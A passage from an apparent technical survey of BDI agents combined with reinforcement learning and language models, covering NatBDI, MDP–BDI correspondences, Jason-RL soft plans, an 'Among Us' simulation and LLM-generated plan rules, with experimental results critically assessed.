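| Melt | 0 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| | 4 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| | 7 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| | 10 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| | 13 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

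The plan rules accounted for most of the agent's performance. Even the policy's 0.66 on the easy task overstates its ability, because picking up any non-living object earns half the points, and most objects in the game are non-living. Its 0.03 on "melt" came from random moves that happened to end in the right room. More training did not help on "melt", and on the easy task it eventually made the policy worse.

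With all 13 rules, the agent still averaged 16.7 policy actions per variation of "melt". One would expect this average if six of the nine variations succeeded and the other three fell through to the policy, which used up its 50 turns and earned nothing. Some variations have a broken stove, which no rule covered. The policy is the fallback for such cases, but it was too weak to help.

Ichida and colleagues drew up their rules by studying the step-by-step solutions that ScienceWorld's creators supply, and generated the rules for moving between rooms automatically from near-optimal routes found by a search program. The rules therefore contained most of the solution, so the experiment does not show that 13 rules of common sense beat hundreds of episodes of training. It also did not include an ordinary BDI program with symbolic beliefs, so it does not show whether using sentences and NLI is less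 reliable than exact matching.

In a second experiment, Ichida and colleagues kept all the rules and changed only the NLI model. The benchmark column gives each model's accuracy on MultiNLI, a standard test of sentence pairs.

| NLI model | Parameters | Benchmark accuracy | Find a non-living thing | Melt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 90.8% | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 84.6% | 0.84 | 0.33 |
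| MiniLM | 22 million | 82.2% | 0.69 | 0.23 |

A drop of less than nine points in accuracy on the benchmark cut the score on "melt" by two thirds, because plans are nested. If the model misjudges a context condition, the agent picks an irrelevant rule or finds none, and it can't reach any of the later subgoals. With RoBERTa-large, the agent used between five and six rules per variation of "melt". As a rough illustration, the chance of getting six judgements in a row right is 56 per cent at an accuracy of 90.8 per cent, and 31 per cent at 82.2 per cent. The real judgements differ in difficulty from the benchmark's and are not independent, but small differences in accuracy will compound in this way in any agent that chains fuzzy tests.

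In an ordinary BDI program, a false belief can lead to the wrong plan, but the program checks each plan's condition against the belief base exactly. In NatBDI, this check can also give the wrong result when every belief is true and every rule is sound. The developer can read the beliefs and rules and still be unable to tell which rule the agent will choose.

These results come from two tasks, one with nine variations, and from language models that date from 2019 and 2020. Current models would misjudge fewer sentence pairs, and a stronger policy might have dealt with the broken stove. The experiment cannot show how much of the advantage of written rules would then remain, or whether the fuzzy test would become reliable enough that its errors could be ignored.

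### What later work has done with the design

Reviewers have mostly treated NatBDI as a proof of concept. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), which compares language-model agents with classic multi-agent systems, calls it a notable example of BDI in natural language and says the design is more transparent and may need less retraining when someone changes a plan. Ciatto and colleagues distinguish NatBDI from their own system because NatBDI uses a language model to select plans but never to write them.

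Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026), in *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, aimed to remove two of NatBDI's limits. People had to write its plans, and each plan named particular objects, so a rule for fetching a metal pot could not be used to fetch a cup. In their agent, a language model writes the plans, with slots in place of names. This requires two kinds of belief. Schema beliefs describe the type of problem, such as one that involves computing a ratio, and ground beliefs hold the particular values. A question about how long a marathon runner would need to reach the Moon has the same schema beliefs as one about a snail crossing the Sahara, so the agent can reuse the runner's plan for the snail.

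Lawton and colleagues also changed how the agent matches plans to beliefs. They replaced the matrix of sentence pairs with a single prompt containing the intention, the beliefs and the whole plan library, from which the language model selects the plan that fits. The model can take several beliefs into account together, which NatBDI's formula could not do, but a developer can no longer inspect separate judgements to find the one that went wrong. To decide when a task is finished, they prefer an exact test of whether the belief base contains a value under a given name, such as `final_answer`. This test needs no language model, but it shows only that the agent has stored an answer, not whether the answer is right.

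Using the small model Qwen3-8B, the agent correctly answered 9.4 per cent of 53 questions from the easiest level of GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. Starting it with plans from an earlier agent did not change the score. The score rose to 13.2 per cent when Lawton and colleagues let the agent revise its plans over several rounds after wrong answers and counted a question as correct if the agent got it right in any round. They attribute most failures to unreliable web search and poor use of tools, so the scores are weak evidence of whether the new matching is better than the old.

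A direct test of the original design would need more tasks and a standard BDI interpreter. *Instructing BDI Agents with Natural Language* (2026), a student project outline from the University of Manchester, proposes rebuilding NatBDI in an existing framework such as Jason and running it on more ScienceWorld tasks. If time allows, the agent would also gain another fallback, in which it asks a person what to do and adds the answer to its plan library.

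## Desires and rewards: goals pursued through trained policies

In a BDI program, a desire, or goal, is a statement that should become true, such as `delivered(sample17)`. The hospital robot can adopt this goal when a nurse sends a request and drop it when the nurse cancels. A reward is a number calculated by a rule that the designer chooses before training. Training shapes a policy to collect as much reward as possible, and afterwards the robot runs only the policy. The designer's priorities then affect each move only through the policy's learned values.

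### The same errand with a goal and with a reward

Suppose the robot's reward is +20 for handing over the sample and −1 for every move, with no penalty for bumping into trolleys. Shoving past a trolley in the corridor takes four moves, and going round it takes six. Without discounting later rewards, shoving past earns 20 − 4 = 16 and going round earns 20 − 6 = 14, so a perfectly trained policy will shove past the trolley.

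The goal `delivered(sample17)` contains nothing about trolleys either, and a plan rule that drives straight ahead will hit them just as often. But after the first complaint, a BDI programmer can add a context condition that rules out that plan when a trolley is in the way, and the interpreter will apply it the next time it selects a plan. The designer of the learner has to add a penalty and train again, and the size of the penalty matters. With a penalty of 1, shoving still earns 15 and the robot keeps doing it. With a penalty of 5, it goes round this trolley but will still hit one whenever the detour takes more than five extra moves.

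Rewards do have an advantage for preferences that apply during every task. *A Hybrid POMDP-BDI Agent Architecture with Online Stochastic Planning and Plan Caching* (Rens and Moodley, 2018) gives the example of a planetary rover that should avoid moist areas so that its parts don't rust. This preference isn't a separate task, but applies while the rover collects gas, takes measurements and drives to its charger. One term in a reward function covers all of these activities, whereas a BDI programmer would have to combine the preference with every other goal. Similarly, the hospital wants its robot to avoid the trolleys on every errand.

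### What carries over between BDI agents and Markov decision processes

The standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learner's task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It includes the states, the actions, the reward and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. Solving an MDP means finding the best policy. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent cannot see the state directly and has to work with the probabilities of the possible states, as the Belief-State Engine does.

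*On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture* (Simari and Parsons, 2006) compares MDP and BDI agents piece by piece. It takes the basic correspondences between them from *On Partially Observable MDPs and BDI Models* (Schut, Wooldridge and Parsons, 2002).

| MDP | BDI agent | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| States, actions, transitions | States, actions, transitions | The same for a given agent and environment |
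| Probability distribution over states | Beliefs | Both identify the current state |
| Policy | Intentions and the plans for them | Each can yield the other, under conditions |
| Reward function | Desires | Left out of the comparison |

Simari and Parsons left out the last pair, rewards and desires, because a reward only determines a policy and a desire is only a step toward an intention. Their results therefore cover what the two agents do, with little about what the agents want.

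To get a plan from a policy, one starts in the current state and follows the policy's actions, assuming that each has its most likely outcome, until the value of the states stops rising. That last state becomes the intention, and the actions leading to it become the plan. Simari and Parsons also proved that a BDI agent's own plans will agree with an optimal policy under some assumptions. If actions have known outcomes, the agent must choose the intention with the highest reward and then the plan with the highest reward. If outcomes are uncertain, both choices must maximise expected utility. The two models must also break ties in the same way.

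The second condition is hard to meet. A BDI agent normally chooses an intention before it looks for a plan. To choose the best intention, it would have to know how many resources each one would take and how risky each would be before it has a plan for any of them. Simari and Parsons say this is why BDI agents struggle to behave optimally.

Conversely, they turn a plan into a policy by giving values to the states along its path. If the robot plans to go from the ward to the service lift and on to the laboratory, these places might get the values 1, 2 and 3, and everywhere else gets 0. The standard value iteration algorithm then spreads the values outwards, so that each remaining place gets a discounted value from its neighbours. The robot then has an action to take even if it strays into the courtyard. When the algorithm stops early, the robot returns to the path by the shortest route, even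 if a better route to the laboratory exists.

This translation reproduces the robot's movements but does not record the reason for them. The values 1, 2 and 3 make the robot follow the path, and they would be the same if it were fetching linen. The translation also omits desires that the agent holds but has not adopted. The policy is what Simari and Parsons call a "snapshot", and it may no longer be valid if the agent changes its intention. One could avoid this by working out in advance what the BDI agent would intend in every state, but that takes at least as much computation as solving the MDP directly.

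Which model performs better in practice depends on the size of the problem. In their later book, *Markov Decision Processes and the Belief-Desire-Intention Model*, Simari and Parsons compared the two on TileWorld, a simulated grid in which an agent tries to reach holes that appear and disappear. The MDP agent did consistently better in small worlds but lost this advantage in worlds too large to solve exactly.

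### Several goals with adjustable weights

Rens and Moodley keep explicit goals but let a POMDP planner choose the actions. Their agent's beliefs are a probability distribution over states. The designer gives every goal g a weight W(g), with all weights adding up to 1, and a satisfaction function σ, which measures from 0 to 1 how far a state fulfils the goal. The agent also keeps a desire level D(g) for each goal. In the version of the rule that Rens and Moodley propose for several intentions, the level of every goal that is not currently an intention rises after each action:

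$$D(g) \leftarrow D(g) + W(g)\,\bigl(1-\sigma_g(B)\bigr)$$

Here σ_g(B) is the goal's expected satisfaction given the agent's beliefs B. Suppose the hospital robot is delivering a sample, and charging has a weight of 0.3 and a satisfaction of 0.4. The desire to charge then grows by 0.3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.18 per action while the desire to deliver stays constant, so charging eventually becomes the strongest desire.

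The agent then adds charging to its intentions if the designer has listed it as compatible with those already there. The designer would probably list charging and delivery as incompatible, so charging would have to wait. An intention becomes eligible for removal when its satisfaction has risen too little on average over the last few steps (in the experiments, less than 0.05 per step over five steps). Both stuck and completed deliveries meet this condition, because their satisfaction has stopped rising.

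To choose actions, the planner looks a few steps ahead and maximises the weighted satisfaction of all current intentions, minus the cost of acting. For the set of intentions I and an action a with expected cost κ, the value of a single step is

$$\sum_{g \in I} W(g)\,\sigma_g(B) - \kappa(a,B)$$

and the planner adds the expected value of the best actions afterwards. One action can therefore serve several goals at once. The result is a small tree that gives the next action for every observation the agent might make. The agent follows the tree to its end before it plans again, even if its intentions change in the meantime. Rens and Moodley consider this safe because the trees are short. They used a depth of three, and describe depths above about seven as impractical.

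Rens and Moodley tested the agent in two small simulations, with ten trials for each setting. In the first, the agent had 100 actions on a six-by-six grid to visit corners and collect twelve scattered items. With all the weight on collecting, it picked up 11 items on average. With the weight split equally between two corners, it visited them 4.1 and 4.2 times. Rens and Moodley conclude that the agent's dedication to each goal is proportional to its weight, but the results don't quite support this. When all four corners and the items had equal weights, the agent visited each corner between 2.2 and 2.5 times but collected only 0.6 items. The weights affect what the agent does, but a designer would have to find suitable values by experiment.

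In the second simulation, the agent had to keep three batteries charged while holding the total voltage of those in use within a range. With the two goals weighted equally, the voltage was in range 65.8 per cent of the time when the agent could pursue both together, and 53.6 per cent when it had to pursue them one at a time. With most of the weight on charging, pursuing them one at a time did slightly better, at 52 per cent against 50. Neither simulation included a plain POMDP agent or an ordinary BDI agent for comparison. The architecture also has a plan library that stores policies written by hand and old ones worth reusing, but Rens and Moodley had not yet tested it.

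The weights in this design are numbers, like rewards, but no policy is trained on them. The planner recomputes its actions every few steps, so a new weight takes effect with the next plan. This flexibility requires a model of the agent's world, including how often each action fails and how often each sensor is wrong.

### Hard plans and soft plans in Jason-RL

When no such model exists, the agent has to learn from experience. Jason-RL is an extension of the Jason interpreter that confines this learning to particular goals. Bosello and Ricci (2019), in *From Programming Agents to Educating Agents*, call the plans that a developer writes hard plans, to distinguish them from learned soft plans. Either kind can call the other. In the hospital, a hard plan for deliveries could contain the subgoal of crossing the corridor, and a soft plan could do the steering. The developer's part of the soft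 plan might look like this:

```
rl_observe(corridor_crossed, [position, obstacle]).

rl_reward(corridor_crossed, 20) :- at(corridor_end).
rl_reward(corridor_crossed, -1) :- not at(corridor_end).
rl_reward(corridor_crossed, -5) :- bumped(trolley).

rl_terminal(corridor_crossed) :- at(corridor_end).

@action[rl_goal(corridor_crossed),
        rl_param(direction(set(forward, left, right)))]
+!move(Direction) <- move(Direction).

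+!corridor_crossed : rl.expected_return(corridor_crossed, R) & R >= 5
   <- rl.execute(corridor_crossed).
```

The first line selects the beliefs that make up the learner's state, so the learner ignores all other beliefs. The symbol `:-` means "if". Each reward rule gives a number for the named goal when its condition holds, and the interpreter adds the numbers from all the rules that apply, so a bump brings a total penalty of 6. The terminal rule defines the end of an episode, which is one attempt at the task. The line beginning with `@action` marks an ordinary plan rule as a move the learner may choose.

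The last rule gives the soft plan a context condition. `rl.expected_return` returns the learner's estimate of future reward from the present situation, and the rule applies only if that estimate is at least 5. Otherwise the agent can use a different plan or go back to training. The check depends on the accuracy of the learner's estimate, which can be wrong, much like a classifier's confidence score.

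Jason normally executes the next written step of an intention. When that step is `rl.execute`, the extended reasoning cycle does the following:

1. It reads the selected observations from the belief base.
2. It adds up the rewards whose conditions hold and checks whether the episode has ended.
3. It gathers the moves marked for this goal and removes any whose context conditions fail.
4. It passes all this to the learner, which updates its estimates if it is still training and returns one move.
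5. It puts the move on top of the intention, with another call to `rl.execute` underneath unless the episode is over.

The agent therefore schedules each learned move like any other step and can attend to another intention between moves. The programmer can also use a context condition to prevent a move in certain situations, whatever the learner's estimates. The interpreter does not depend on a particular learning algorithm. Bosello and Ricci started with SARSA, which is similar to Q-learning but updates its estimates with the value of the action the agent takes next, instead of the value of the best available action.

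This design restores some of what a bare policy lacks: a named goal that the agent can adopt or drop at run time, and a reward that people can read in the belief base. But the reward rules affect behaviour only through training. If a technician deletes the −5 for bumping trolleys from a fully trained robot, the robot will still avoid them. If it was trained without that penalty, adding the rule afterwards won't stop it hitting them. The rewards written in the belief base can therefore differ from those the policy was trained on. Changes to other beliefs take effect the next time the robot selects a plan.

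Bosello and Ricci first tested their agent on a grid of about five by five squares, where it had to reach a fixed target. It learned a policy in about 1,000 episodes and came close to the shortest routes after about 5,000. They make no performance claims from so small a problem. This first version handled only goals that the agent can finish. A goal such as keeping the battery above 30 per cent has no natural end, so supporting it would mean rethinking the terminal rule.

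An older hybrid, BDI-FALCON, converts learned behaviour back into plans. When it has no plan for a situation, it follows the learner's suggestions. If these succeed, it stores the starting state, the goal and the sequence of actions as a new plan, and later adjusts its confidence in the plan according to the results. A developer can read such a plan, unlike a soft plan's neural network.

### A model car at a junction

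In a larger test of Jason-RL, Bosello's master's thesis project, *Integrating BDI and Reinforcement Learning* (2020), used it to drive a simulated one-tenth-scale car round a track with a junction and two possible destinations. Hard plans contained the directions. To reach the first destination, the car had to follow the street to the junction, turn left, and follow the street again. To reach the second, it had to go straight on at the junction. Following the street, turning left and going straight on were soft plans, each trained separately.

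The car measured distances with a laser scanner (LIDAR), which returned 1,080 values per scan. Bosello kept only the forward-facing half and averaged it into 20 values, which a neural network used to choose between driving forward, left and right. The reward was 50 for reaching the correct next area and −50 for reaching a wrong one. Each forward move had a reward of 0.2, and each turn had a smaller reward of 0.05 to discourage zigzagging.

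The published reward rules contain no penalty for a crash. An automatic emergency brake outside the learner activates when a collision is imminent and ends the episode, so the car loses any reward it would have collected later. That loss discourages crashes on a track where crashing always ends the attempt, but it would not discourage a robot from bumping into hospital trolleys, because the robot can keep driving afterwards.

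An episode can end in success or failure, so hard plans check the outcome. If the car is in the right area, the hard plan continues with the directions. If the car has made an emergency stop, the hard plan calls the soft plan again. If the car has taken a wrong turn, the hard plan returns it to the last correct point. The simulation did this by placing the car there, but a real car would have to plan a new route.

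The agent learned all three soft plans and reached both destinations. Bosello reports this with graphs of average reward during training, but gives no success rate for complete trips. Bosello argues that a plain reinforcement learner would need more training, or might never learn the task, because such learners struggle with long sequences of decisions. That is plausible, but Bosello left the comparison for future work, so the experiment shows only that the combination can work.

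The room was too small for a junction, so the real car learned only to drive round a plain track, without the BDI part. Bosello trained it from scratch on the real track, so the experiment did not test whether the simulated policy would transfer. Training took three hours at an eighth of the car's top speed, and the resulting policy also worked at a quarter of top speed. Its average reward per episode was about 40, compared with 5 for random driving.

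Several things that were easy in simulation took work on the real car. Its laser scanner returned faulty readings, which Bosello had to filter out. The car also kept moving while the program was choosing an action. If the program ran too slowly, the scene changed too much between decisions, and if it ran too fast, the car could not detect the effects of its actions.

Timing also affected the reward, because a program that makes more decisions per second collects more rewards per second. Bosello had to rescale the reward to suit the real car's timing. The goal of reaching area A needs no such adjustment, because whether the car is there doesn't depend on how often the program makes decisions.

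The real car's reward was also new. It was proportional to speed, up to 0.09 per step, with a small bonus for distance from the nearest obstacle. This resembles a reward for fast delivery with an extra term for trolleys. The size of the bonus determines how much speed the car gives up for safety.

### Learners and BDI agents in "Among Us"

In Jason-RL, the learner has to discover which actions are good. In *Together Is Better!*, Parmiggiani, Ferrando and Mascardi (2025) let another agent teach the learner. They wrote a Q-learner entirely in Jason plan rules and stored each entry in its table as a belief, `st_act(S, A, V)`, where V is the value of taking action A in state S. A teacher agent can send the learner a belief of the form `ext_st_act(S, A, V)`. From then on, whenever the learner tries that action in that state, it stores the teacher's value instead of updating from what it just experienced.

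The main attraction of the design is that anyone can read which values came from the teacher. A taught value makes an action more or less attractive, but the learner may still try that action while exploring, whereas a shield would block it outright. The learner also cannot correct a bad lesson through experience, because the teacher's value always replaces its own. Parmiggiani and colleagues suggest that a future learner could decide how far to trust its teacher. They confirmed that learners adopted what the teacher taught, but report no figures.

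Their main experiments left the teacher out and compared teams in a simulation of the video game "Among Us". Crewmates carry out repairs on a spaceship while impostors, who look just like them, try to kill them without being identified. Crewmates can accuse a player and vote to expel them. The crew wins by finishing the repairs or expelling all the impostors, and the impostors win by eliminating the crew.

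The crewmates were BDI agents throughout. Parmiggiani and colleagues first tried three hand-written strategies for the impostors and kept the most successful, which they call methodical. A methodical impostor kills a lone crewmate, and when several are in the room it kills one with a fixed probability. They then set the crewmates' skill so that games against these impostors were roughly even. Finally, they replaced some or all of the four impostors with learners, which had a table of only 90 values.

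| Team of impostors | Games won |
|---|---|
| 4 learners | 17.5% |
| 2 learners, 2 BDI agents | 44.4% |
| 4 BDI agents | 52% |
| 1 learner, 3 BDI agents | 55% |

Training led the learners to kill only when nobody else could see. This kept them safe but lost games, because crewmates tend to start out in groups and the learners wasted the opening pretending to work. BDI team-mates broke up the groups, which gave the learners more chances to kill unseen. Parmiggiani and colleagues think a single learner helps a team of BDI agents because it is almost impossible to catch.

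Symbolic advice is easy to read, but someone still has to know whether it is good. For example, the teacher's sample lesson in the paper gives killing a value of 0 when two or more crewmates are present and 2 when only one is. That would have reinforced the caution that made the all-learner team lose.

The result for four learners is far enough below the rest to be convincing. The claim that a mixed team plays best depends on the gap between 52 and 55 per cent, and the text gives neither the number of games nor a margin of error. Even with 500 games per team, chance would often produce a gap of three percentage points. The other mixed team did worse than the team of BDI agents. Each agent in the mixed teams was either a BDI agent or a learner, so the results don't show what happens when a BDI program and a learner share one agent's decisions.

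Parmiggiani and colleagues count fewer than 20 papers that combine BDI with reinforcement learning. They compare eight systems from the past decade, including their own, and classify the test problems used for five of them as toy examples, in most cases following the original papers' descriptions. Among more recent systems, NatBDI is one of the few with detailed measurements. It falls back on a trained policy when no written rule applies.

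### Goals translated from ordinary language

In all of these systems, the goals are in a form the program can use, but hospital staff will ask for things in their own words. Frering and colleagues (2025), whose language model extracts goals for a symbolic planner, and Gatti and colleagues (2025) have built agents that handle such requests. According to Agiollo and Omicini, the language model also explains the agent's actions to people, but it does not choose between goals or improve the plans.

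This division keeps the language model from controlling the robot's movements, but what the robot does still depends on how the model translates instructions into goals. If a nurse writes, "Take sample 19 first, 17 can wait until you've charged," the model might produce `!taken(sample19)`. No plan rule has that trigger, so the interpreter has no plan to run and the mistake shows up at once. A developer can prevent such errors by accepting only goals for which the plan library has a rule.

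If the model names the wrong sample and produces `!delivered(sample17)`, this check won't catch the error. The goal is valid, the corridor rule applies, and the robot delivers the wrong sample without a failed step. The agent's record will contain a sound reason for every action, because each action served the stored goal.

The model might also produce both delivery goals correctly but leave out the nurse's conditions about order and charging. The goal `delivered(S)` cannot express "first" or "until", so the programmer's selection function decides which sample goes first. To keep the nurse's conditions, a programmer would have to provide goals that can express them.

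A wrong goal is harder to correct than a wrong belief. If the robot wrongly believes that the corridor is clear, its camera may soon detect a bed there, but no sensor can detect that the nurse meant sample 19. An LLM agent still has the nurse's sentence in its record and may notice the mistake when rereading it, whereas a BDI interpreter that received only the symbol has nothing to check the goal against. The simplest precaution is to store the original sentence with the goal and have the robot repeat the goal to the nurse before it sets off.

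A mistranslation usually affects only one errand, whereas a badly designed reward affects every errand until someone retrains the policy. The nurse can cancel a mistranslated goal as soon as someone notices. In both cases, the agent competently pursues something nobody wanted, which is a central problem in alignment.

### Learning which goals to adopt

Programmers or users supply the goals in every system described so far, and the survey by Agiollo and Omicini contains hardly any work in which a learned component supplies them. Many of the papers it lists under representing desires instead train networks to infer what other agents want from their behaviour, and others leave an agent's goals implicit in a language model's internal representation.

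Agiollo and Omicini list three systems under intention filtering: DECKARD, in which a language model splits a goal into subgoals that a reinforcement learner then verifies; a conversational agent by Ichida and Meneguzzi; and NatBDI. They describe the filtering in all three as implicit, happening inside a larger neural process. A developer could not identify the step where the agent preferred one desire to another.

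Reliability is the main obstacle here too. A language model may propose goals that are irrelevant, impossible or inconsistent with the agent's beliefs, and a filter for such goals is hard to train because circumstances keep changing. Agiollo and Omicini suggest letting a model propose goals and having a symbolic procedure check them before the agent adopts them. Such a check could reject a delivery to a ward that doesn't exist, but could not establish whether a possible delivery is worth making.

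There are probably two further reasons. First, AgentSpeak lacks Bratman's filter, so researchers who work with it have no existing step that a learner could take over. Second, training requires a way to judge the choice of goals, and the reward for a soft plan only measures progress towards a goal already chosen. To train a component that chooses between delivering a sample and charging the battery, the designer needs another reward that compares the two, and training then fixes the priorities that explicit goals were supposed to leave open. Rens and Moodley avoid this by having the designer set the weights by hand, so their agent manages several goals without learning how much each one matters.

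## Plans written by a language model while the agent runs

The hospital robot gives up on its delivery when the main corridor and the service lift are both out of use, because it has no plan rule for the courtyard. A soft plan doesn't solve this, because someone has to train it beforehand. Several research groups therefore have a language model write the missing rule when the agent needs it.

### Plan rules and action sequences

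A classical planner, such as STRIPS from 1971, starts with a description of each action's effects and its preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform the action. For `go(courtyard)`, the precondition might be that the robot is at an unlocked courtyard door, and the effect that it is in the courtyard. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to the goal.

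Ciatto and colleagues list three differences between such a sequence and a BDI plan rule. The goal in a rule's trigger is often just a name, and the program doesn't define what must be true once the agent has achieved it. BDI actions have no stated preconditions or effects, because they call software or hardware whose results are hard to predict. A rule can also contain subgoals, and the interpreter chooses how to pursue each one only when it reaches that subgoal.

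Because of the first two differences, someone has to write the missing descriptions before a classical planner can be connected to an AgentSpeak program. This is laborious, and the descriptions are often unavailable for environments that change a lot. Hierarchical task network planning, which breaks tasks into smaller tasks, is closer to how subgoals work, but it also needs tasks with preconditions and effects. BDI researchers have mostly used it to look ahead in an existing plan library and check whether some chain of rules leads to the goal.

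When people write every plan in the library, the agent does only what they foresaw, which gives the developer control but also limits the agent. Burattini, Baiardi and colleagues, in *The Gap Between BDI Agents and Semantic Hypermedia* (2025), consider BDI agents well suited to controllable, predictable and explainable behaviour, but point out that the developer has to anticipate every situation the agent may meet. This is a particular problem on the Web, where an agent may discover what it can do on a page only by visiting it.

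### Asking a language model for a rule

At the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI) in 2025, Ciatto and colleagues presented a procedure that adds rules to the library without changing how the interpreter uses them. They built it in JaKtA, a version of AgentSpeak embedded in the programming language Kotlin. The procedure takes a goal and returns a set of plan rules, at least one of which has that goal as its trigger. The set must meet four constraints:

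1. No two rules have both the same trigger and the same context condition.
2. The rules use beliefs and goals the agent already knows, where these help.
3. The rules may also use new beliefs and goals.
4. The rules may not use actions the agent does not have.

The last two constraints matter most. An invented goal has no effect until it has a rule of its own, and the agent can affect the world only through actions that the programmer supplied, however many layers of invented goals the model adds. A model could invent the goal `courtyard_crossed` for the hospital robot, but not the action `force_door`. But the fourth constraint does not restrict how a rule combines the permitted actions. A generated rule that uses only `go` and `hand_over` could still leave a blood sample in the wrong department.

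The agent can call the procedure in two ways. In the on-demand version, `generate_plan` is an action that a programmer can put in any rule. The hospital robot could have a third delivery rule:

```
+!delivered(S) : holding(S) & blocked(main_corridor)
                 & not working(service_lift)
   <- generate_plan(other_route(S)); !other_route(S).
```

Anyone who reads this library can see when the robot will call the language model. If the model returns nothing usable, the action fails the way any other action can.

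In the reactive version, the agent calls the model automatically. Every agent has a built-in rule that responds to the failure of a goal G:

```
-G : missing_plan_for(G)
   <- generate_plan(G); G.
```

The minus sign marks the failure. If the goal failed for lack of a rule, the agent has the language model write one and then tries the goal again. The programmer no longer has to predict which goals will need a new rule.

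In the prototype, "lack of a rule" means that the library contains no rule with the right trigger, and the system calls the model only in that case. Riccardo Battistini, who developed the prototype with Ciatto and colleagues, describes the details in a master's thesis (2025). If rules with the right trigger exist but their context conditions all fail, the system records which conditions failed and generates nothing. This is the hospital robot's situation, because it has two delivery rules and can use neither. Reactive generation would therefore not find the courtyard, and the programmer would have to foresee that both rules could fail and add the on-demand rule above.

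Battistini also outlines a proactive version, in which a background intention looks for goals that have no rules and has rules written for them in advance. This can reduce waiting, but another intention may pursue one of these goals before its rules are ready.

### The prompt and the answer

To call the model, the program converts the agent's state into text. The prompt contains the goal and its meaning, the beliefs, goals and actions that the agent could have, and those it has now. The possible beliefs matter because a good rule may have to check for obstacles even if the agent cannot currently see one. The rest of the prompt, which is the same every time, explains what a BDI agent is, gives the constraints and the answer format, and adds general advice, such as breaking the task into smaller ones.

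The model may misread the names in the program, so Ciatto and colleagues extended JaKtA to let programmers describe each belief, goal and action in ordinary language. A programmer writes once that `obstacle(Direction)` means there is an obstacle in that direction, and the program fills in the direction for each such belief the agent holds.

The model answers in YAML, a text format common in configuration files, because its training data probably contained much more YAML than AgentSpeak. A rule for the hospital robot might look like this:

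```
EVENT: achieve other_route(S)
CONDITIONS:
  - holding(S)
OPERATIONS:
  - execute go(courtyard)
  - execute go(laboratory)
  - execute hand_over(S)
```

The keyword `execute` marks an action, and `achieve` marks a goal. An ordinary parser turns the text into plan rules and adds them to the library, and the agent keeps running and treats them like its existing rules. The parser can reject badly formed rules but cannot check whether well-formed ones will work.

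Generated rules also lack one of AgentSpeak's safeguards, the tags that record where a belief came from. Battistini's prototype ignores these tags because the model does not write them, so a generated rule cannot require the robot to have seen an obstacle itself.

### An invented goal that needs its own rule

The agent in the grid example can move in eight directions and perceives only the neighbouring squares. It starts with the goal `reach(home)` and no rules. Ciatto and colleagues wrote the following example of a good answer themselves:

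```
+!reach(Obj) : there_is(Obj, here).

+!reach(Obj) : there_is(Obj, Dir)
   <- move(Dir).

+!reach(Obj) : not there_is(Obj, _)
   <- ?random_free_dir(Dir); move(Dir); !reach(Obj).
```

The first rule has no steps because it applies when the agent is already at the object. The second moves the agent onto a neighbouring square that contains the object. The third applies when the object is nowhere in view (the underscore stands for any direction). The agent then moves one square in a random free direction and pursues the same goal again. All three rules use the variable `Obj`, so the agent could use them later to reach a box.

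The question mark in the third rule marks a goal to find something out. The second call to the model, for the invented goal `random_free_dir`, might return this rule:

```
+?random_free_dir(Dir) : free(Dir) & Dir \= here.
```

This rule needs no steps either, because its context condition finds the answer to the question, which is a direction that is free and is not the agent's own square.

The rule doesn't make the choice random, though. If the interpreter always takes the first match in the belief base, the agent will choose the same direction every time it returns to a square, and it may move back and forth between two squares forever. A developer who skims the library could easily miss this, because the goal's name suggests a random choice.

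### Twenty runs on the grid

Ciatto and colleagues tested the reactive version on this task with four language models and five runs each. They compared the generated rules with three reference rules written by experts. The figures in the table are averages per run, except those in the first column of results.

| Model | Reached home | Rules | Rules with variables | Useless rules | Misused goals | Misused beliefs |
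|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5 of 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 3 of 5 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2 of 5 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rule is useless if the agent cannot run it or a more general rule already covers it. A goal or belief is misused if the model used it in a sense that does not fit the programmer's description.

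The measures of quality did not predict success. Gemini wrote only general rules and misused nothing, but its agent got home just once. GPT-4.1 misused an average of one goal per run, yet its agent always got home. A developer who judged the rules by these measures would have preferred Gemini's.

Five runs are also too few to measure a success rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of five successes in a row is p⁵, so the lowest rate that is compatible with GPT-4.1's result at 95 per cent confidence is

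$$p = 0.025^{1/5} \approx 0.48$$

An agent that gets home only about half the time could have produced the perfect score. Gemini's single success is compatible with any success rate from under 1 per cent to about 72 per cent. The experiment shows that a language model can write working rules for this task, but it gives little basis for ranking the four models. Their developers have since replaced all four with stronger models.

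### A larger test, with and without descriptions

Battistini ran 360 trials on a five-by-five grid with three obstacles, using GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and two other models. The trials varied in temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and in how much help the prompt contained. Some prompts had only the names of beliefs, goals and actions, some added the programmer's descriptions, and some also included advice about the grid and how to use the actions. Each percentage below comes from about 30 trials.

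| Model | Names only | With descriptions | With descriptions and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 63% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7% | 0% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 11% |

The project relied on the everyday meaning of names, but in this test names were almost useless without explanations. The explanations also took some effort to write. The full prompt has 1,041 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), while the three reference rules have about 100. Much of the prompt is reusable, but for a task this small, a programmer who can write the advice can write the rules more quickly. The method would save work if one set of descriptions served many unforeseen goals, but neither test examined this.

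The tests also give no evidence that calling the model repeatedly helps, as in the example of the random direction. The agent called the model more than once in only eight of the 360 runs, and it got home in none of them. The table leaves these runs out, so it slightly overstates success. The task did not require a second call, since the agent had an action that returned a free direction. Models did invent useful goals when they wrote the rules for those goals in the same answer.

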